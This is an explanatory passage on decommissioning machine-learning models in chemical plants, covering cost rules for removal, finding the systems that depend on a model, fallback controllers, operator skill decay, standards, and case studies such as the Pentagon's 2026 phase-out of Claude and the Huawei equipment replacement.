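Some arguments for leaving a contained model alone are strong. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safeguard doesn't get harder to verify as the main controller gets more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when that controller changes. If a model can't push the plant outside limits that engineers have verified, replacing it may be riskier than keeping it.

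But this argument covers only harms that someone has set a limit to prevent, and the 0.8% reading doesn't break any limit. Hobbs and colleagues themselves say that such safeguards don't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners call network controls around obsolete products "temporary measures" and want a timeline for replacing the products. Lee works for Cisco, which sells firewalls, but still calls applying the approved patch the best option. Controls around a model should also be temporary, because each year without an accident makes replacing the model harder to justify, while the people who understood its limits leave. If each of the example plant's four remaining shutdowns has a 10% chance of leaving a protective measure switched off by mistake, the chance that this happens at least once is 34%.

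Containment also has running costs. If treating 0.4% as the impurity limit costs $50,000 a year in extra steam, the owner will spend $850,000 over 17 years, which could easily be more than the price of a new soft sensor.

Keeping a faulty model indefinitely seems reasonable only if its worst undetected error is tolerable and somebody keeps testing the protection around it. A sensor that reads 15 ppm low on a screen may qualify if the product is well below its limit, but one that controls a product with 1.4% impurity does not. In most other cases, the owner should let permission to run the model expire at the next planned shutdown, and renew it only after engineers have retested the limits and recorded why a replacement still isn't possible. A Simplex backup also makes a replacement easier to try, which was its original purpose.

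## Removing a model from service

Letting permission to run a model expire helps only if the owner can remove the model and still run the plant. Owners remove models for five common reasons, and the time they have to do it varies greatly with the reason.

| Trigger | What the owner notices | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy | Drift alarms return after each retraining | Usually until the next planned shutdown |
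| Uncorrectable fault | The vendor or an engineer confirms that no fix is coming | Hours if somebody could be hurt, otherwise months |
| End of support | A notice from the supplier | The supplier decides |
| Changed process | A new catalyst, feedstock or product | Until the change, which the owner schedules |
| Government order | A law, a contract clause or a letter from a regulator | The order sets a deadline |

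CISA and its co-authors want owners to set thresholds for going back to conventional control, for example when a model's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. Owners should write down these thresholds, like rollback conditions, before the model goes into service.

### A decision rule, and why it favours waiting

For a fault that can cost money but is unlikely to injure anybody, the owner can compare two sums over *t* years:

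*cost of keeping* = *t* × (*p* × *D* + *m*)

*cost of removing* = *R* + *t* × *b*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a serious incident, *D* is the damage it would do, and *m* is the yearly cost of working around the fault. *R* is the one-off cost of removal, and *b* is the yearly cost of running without the model.

The sensor from the previous section can read 0.6 points low, and working around it costs $50,000 a year in extra steam. Suppose it is year 14, and there is a 5% chance each year of a $2 million loss from bad product. Removing the sensor would cost $400,000, plus $40,000 a year afterward for extra laboratory tests.

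| Period | Keep | Remove | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $150,000 | $440,000 | Keep |
| 4 years | $600,000 | $560,000 | Remove |
| 16 years (rest of the plant's life) | $2.4 million | $1.04 million | Remove |

Removal pays for itself after about three years and eight months. A manager with a yearly budget will still find it cheaper to wait each year, and over 16 such decisions the plant could lose well over a million dollars.

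Years without a failure make removal seem less worthwhile. If the risk of failure is 5% a year, there is a 60% chance of no failures in ten years, so a decade without one is weak evidence that the risk is lower. If engineers nevertheless cut their estimate to 1% in year 24, removal would take more than 13 years to pay off, and the plant has only six years left. The cost of removal also tends to rise, because the fallback deteriorates and the people who remember how to use it retire.

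Some delay is reasonable. Waiting two years for the shutdown in year 16 costs $220,000 with these figures, so an extra stop that costs more than that isn't worth making. Delay can also make sense if a good replacement is on its way. The owner can guard against endless postponement by always calculating over the plant's remaining life, and by lowering *p* only when engineers have new evidence, such as a test result. Cases where somebody could be injured should be decided by a fixed limit instead of this rule.

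### Finding everything that uses the output

CISA's joint guidance tells owners to keep an inventory of AI components and the components that rely on them. After 14 years the inventory will be incomplete, and no single search will find all the missing uses. Someone in the shipping office may copy the impurity estimate into a spreadsheet that prints quality certificates. An engineer may have trained a second model that uses the estimate as an input.

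| Search | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Control-system configuration | Alarms and controllers that refer to the estimate | Copies under another name |
| Network logs | Computers that read from the sensor's PC | Anything that gets the estimate from the historian |
| Historian access logs | Spreadsheets, reports and other models | Jobs that run less often than the logs go back |
| Interviews with each shift | Habits, such as adding 15 ppm on hot days | Whatever everybody has forgotten |
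| A trial interruption | Anything that fails noticeably | Anything that fails silently |

The last method, which IT staff call a scream test, is to switch something off and see who complains. A one-day test has only about a 3% chance of catching a job that runs once a month, so the test should include the end of a month.

Failures that go unnoticed are the most dangerous. If the sensor stops and the historian keeps repeating its last value, a controller may go on reading 0.8% for weeks. Before stopping the sensor, the engineer should mark its value as invalid and check that every system on the list responds to that mark.

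### Restoring the fallback

When a learned controller is removed, the plant may fall back on a conventional controller that last ran 12 years ago. Since then, operators may have replaced a valve, and deposits may have changed how quickly the process responds, so the old settings could make the temperature swing.

An engineer can test the conventional controller as a fallback with a reversed shadow run, in which it calculates settings from live data while the learned model still controls the plant. If the settings look reasonable, the conventional controller takes over for one shift, then for a week, with the model ready to resume control. The tests should include hot weather and a change of product, since success in mild, steady conditions is weak evidence that the fallback will work in harder ones.

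The fallback for the soft sensor is laboratory testing. The owner should have the laboratory test at the higher rate for a couple of weeks, including nights and weekends, before anyone relies on it. CISA and its co-authors also recommend including the steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system in the plant's existing safety and incident procedures, where operators will look for them in an emergency.

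### Whether operators can still run the plant

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), much of which concerns process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators who only monitor a process lose the skill to control it, yet the plant needs that skill when the automation fails. She also warned that early automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

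CISA and its co-authors list this loss of skill as a risk without measuring it. The measurements come mostly from other fields:

- Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined earlier experiments. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person did worse than about 92% of people fresh from training. Mental tasks suffered more than physical ones.
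- Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising failed instruments.
- Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations without AI before they started using it, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The periods compared were only three months each.

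The Polish study was observational, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. None of the three studies involved chemical operators. Their findings are fairly consistent about the risk, though. An operator will probably remember how to move a valve, but may be slower to notice that a reading is wrong or to work out why.

If 7% of operators leave each year, about 48% of those who worked there before the model will remain after 10 years, and 23% after 20. Refresher training won't be enough for their replacements, who need to learn manual operation from the beginning, ideally from those who remain.

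It is cheaper to maintain the operators' skill while the model is still in service. If each of four crews ran one 12-hour shift a month without the model, the plant would give up about 7% of the model's benefit. A simulator could replace some of those shifts, and it can also let operators practice with failed instruments without causing failures on the real process.

### Switching off and revoking access

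The owner should disconnect the model's output a month or so before a planned shutdown, while the process is steady and the model can still be reconnected. This lets the owner find out whether operators can manage without the model before they have to restart the plant, which is among the hardest things they do. The equipment should be taken out during the shutdown, when engineers can safely change wiring and control programs.

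Engineers must also remove the model's accounts, certificates, API keys and firewall openings, along with any remote access for the vendor. An attacker could use an old account that can still write to a controller, and nobody will be watching it. CISA and its co-authors recommend giving the AI an identity in the logs that differs from ordinary user and machine identities. An engineer can then search for that identity a month after the removal to see whether anything still uses it.

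### Erasing the files, or keeping them

A model's files can reveal a lot about a plant. CISA and its co-authors point out that process measurements used in training may persist "(statistically)" in the model for longer than the plant would otherwise keep them. Even the simple formula used earlier would be useful to a competitor, because its scaling values show that the process normally runs near 150 °C and 8 bar, and its weights show how impurity responds to temperature and pressure. Some kinds of soft sensor store actual training measurements, because they make each estimate by comparing new readings with old ones. Large language models can memorise training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

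The owner has good reason to erase the model, but there may be copies on the main and spare PCs, on the second partition of each, in backups, in escrow and at the vendor. A search by hash finds exact copies but not retrained or converted ones. If the vendor also used the plant's data to improve the general model it sells to its 40 customers, deleting the plant's version doesn't remove the data's influence on the general model.

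Accident investigators need the model to be kept. Suppose a reactor overheats a week before the shutdown at which the owner planned to erase its learned controller. The logs would show which settings the model produced. To learn whether a working thermometer would have changed them, investigators have to rerun the model, which requires its weights, scaling parameters and runtime, as well as the original readings.

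The best compromise seems to be to keep one encrypted copy offline, with its version record and logs, under the control of someone outside the operating team. The owner should erase every other copy and set a date to review the remaining one. Injury claims under the EU's liability rules can arise up to 25 years after a product's sale, so that date may be many years away. For the hosted adviser, the owner can keep only the prompts, documents and answers, and depends on the supplier to have preserved the weights.

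### What the standards cover

The guidance from CISA and its co-authors lists four life-cycle stages, from design to operation and maintenance, but none for retirement. It refers owners to two documents with rules on disposal: the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI and technical specification TS 104 223 from ETSI, a European standards body. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 5338 also address the end of a system's life.

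| Document | On end of life |
|---|---|
| UK code (2025) | Securely delete data and configuration details when decommissioning a model; dispose of assets securely when handing a model or its training data to somebody else; involve whoever is responsible for the data |
| ETSI TS 104 223 (2025) | Much the same, since it builds on the UK code |
| NIST framework (2023) | Have procedures for phasing systems out safely; assign people to switch off systems that don't perform as intended |
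| ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) | Treats disposal as one of the life-cycle processes, adapted from general systems engineering |

The UK and ETSI documents are mainly about secrecy. They set no period for keeping a model, so an owner who followed them could delete one that investigators would need. The companion playbook to NIST's framework is more useful to a plant. It suggests that decommissioning policies cover the systems that depend on the model, data retention, possible future investigations and the move to a replacement. The general standard that ISO/IEC 5338 builds on calls for an archive that allows later reviews of long-term hazards.

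All four apply to AI in any industry, which is probably why they omit the steps that are expensive for a plant: testing conventional control on the live process, checking whether operators can still run it, and fitting the removal around a shutdown that comes every four years.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

A recent example of a forced removal comes from the US military. In February 2026, the Defense Department clashed with Anthropic over limits on using the company's Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, which was already widely embedded in its systems.

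| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | First departmental memo, allowing 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Nearly identical second memo | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | 1 September for them |

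These dates come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). When the laboratory sent that letter, 98 of the 180 days in the second memo had passed. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first heard from the letter had 23 days to find every use of Anthropic's products and 54 to remove them. Breaking Defense notes that software companies often subcontract to one another, so a user may not know that an application relies on Claude.

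The first memo allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative", and only with a plan to reduce the risk, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month to begin the transition to alternatives for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

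On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven, a Palantir system the military uses to analyse intelligence, had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as calling reliance on a single model a mistake. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), published by the South Korean outlet iNews24, relays a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude, later than planned because the model was in several systems. The removal therefore took a little over seven months.

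Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He and Michael both had reasons to describe it as a success, and neither offered measurements. A source close to Palantir had told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping the models was simple, and that the slow parts were disconnecting each integration, getting security approval and retraining users. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

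Kahn described Claude as sitting on top of existing software, with no connection to anything that acts in the physical world. The case is therefore more relevant to the example plant's adviser than to a learned controller. The Pentagon could also choose among several replacements, whereas no one sells a replacement for a soft sensor tuned to one plant.

A removal order can also change while people are carrying it out. On 27 August, the original deadline, a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 in a separate case that the Pentagon could go on removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 20 November, the full court had still not decided whether to rehear that case, though Morse thought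 a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). An owner under a contested order should disconnect the model but keep the sealed copy until the appeals are over, unless the order requires deletion.

### Chinese models and the Huawei precedent

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned American companies against building on Chinese open-weight models, which anybody can download. They proposed barring the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, written for The Record, Smalley (2026) summarises their warning that once the models are established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

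The chairmen's foreword to House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is more careful, using "years" and "billions" for foreign technology in general, with telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE as a main example. It says that replacing AI models "can take months of work". It also says that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product. That seems right, and it is a good reason to insist that a bill of materials list the base model.

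Removing Huawei equipment from US networks has measured costs. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. A March 2020 law set up a program to reimburse them for replacing it, and Congress first provided $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission then put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion, so it could pay only about 40% of each approved claim. Congress did not supply the other $3.08 billion until December 2024, when many carriers still hadn't finished.

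Much of that delay came from a lack of funding, and the rest from work that replacing a model doesn't involve, such as replacing radios on towers. The precedent is therefore weak evidence that replacing an office chatbot would take years. It is more relevant to a plant, where a learned controller may run on an AI chip inside a device that engineers can replace only when the process stops. If an order arrived just after a shutdown at the example plant, the owner would have to wait nearly four years for the next shutdown or pay for an extra one. An owner who has kept the conventional controller working could at least meet a 180-day deadline for disconnecting the model and leave the hardware in place until the plant stops.
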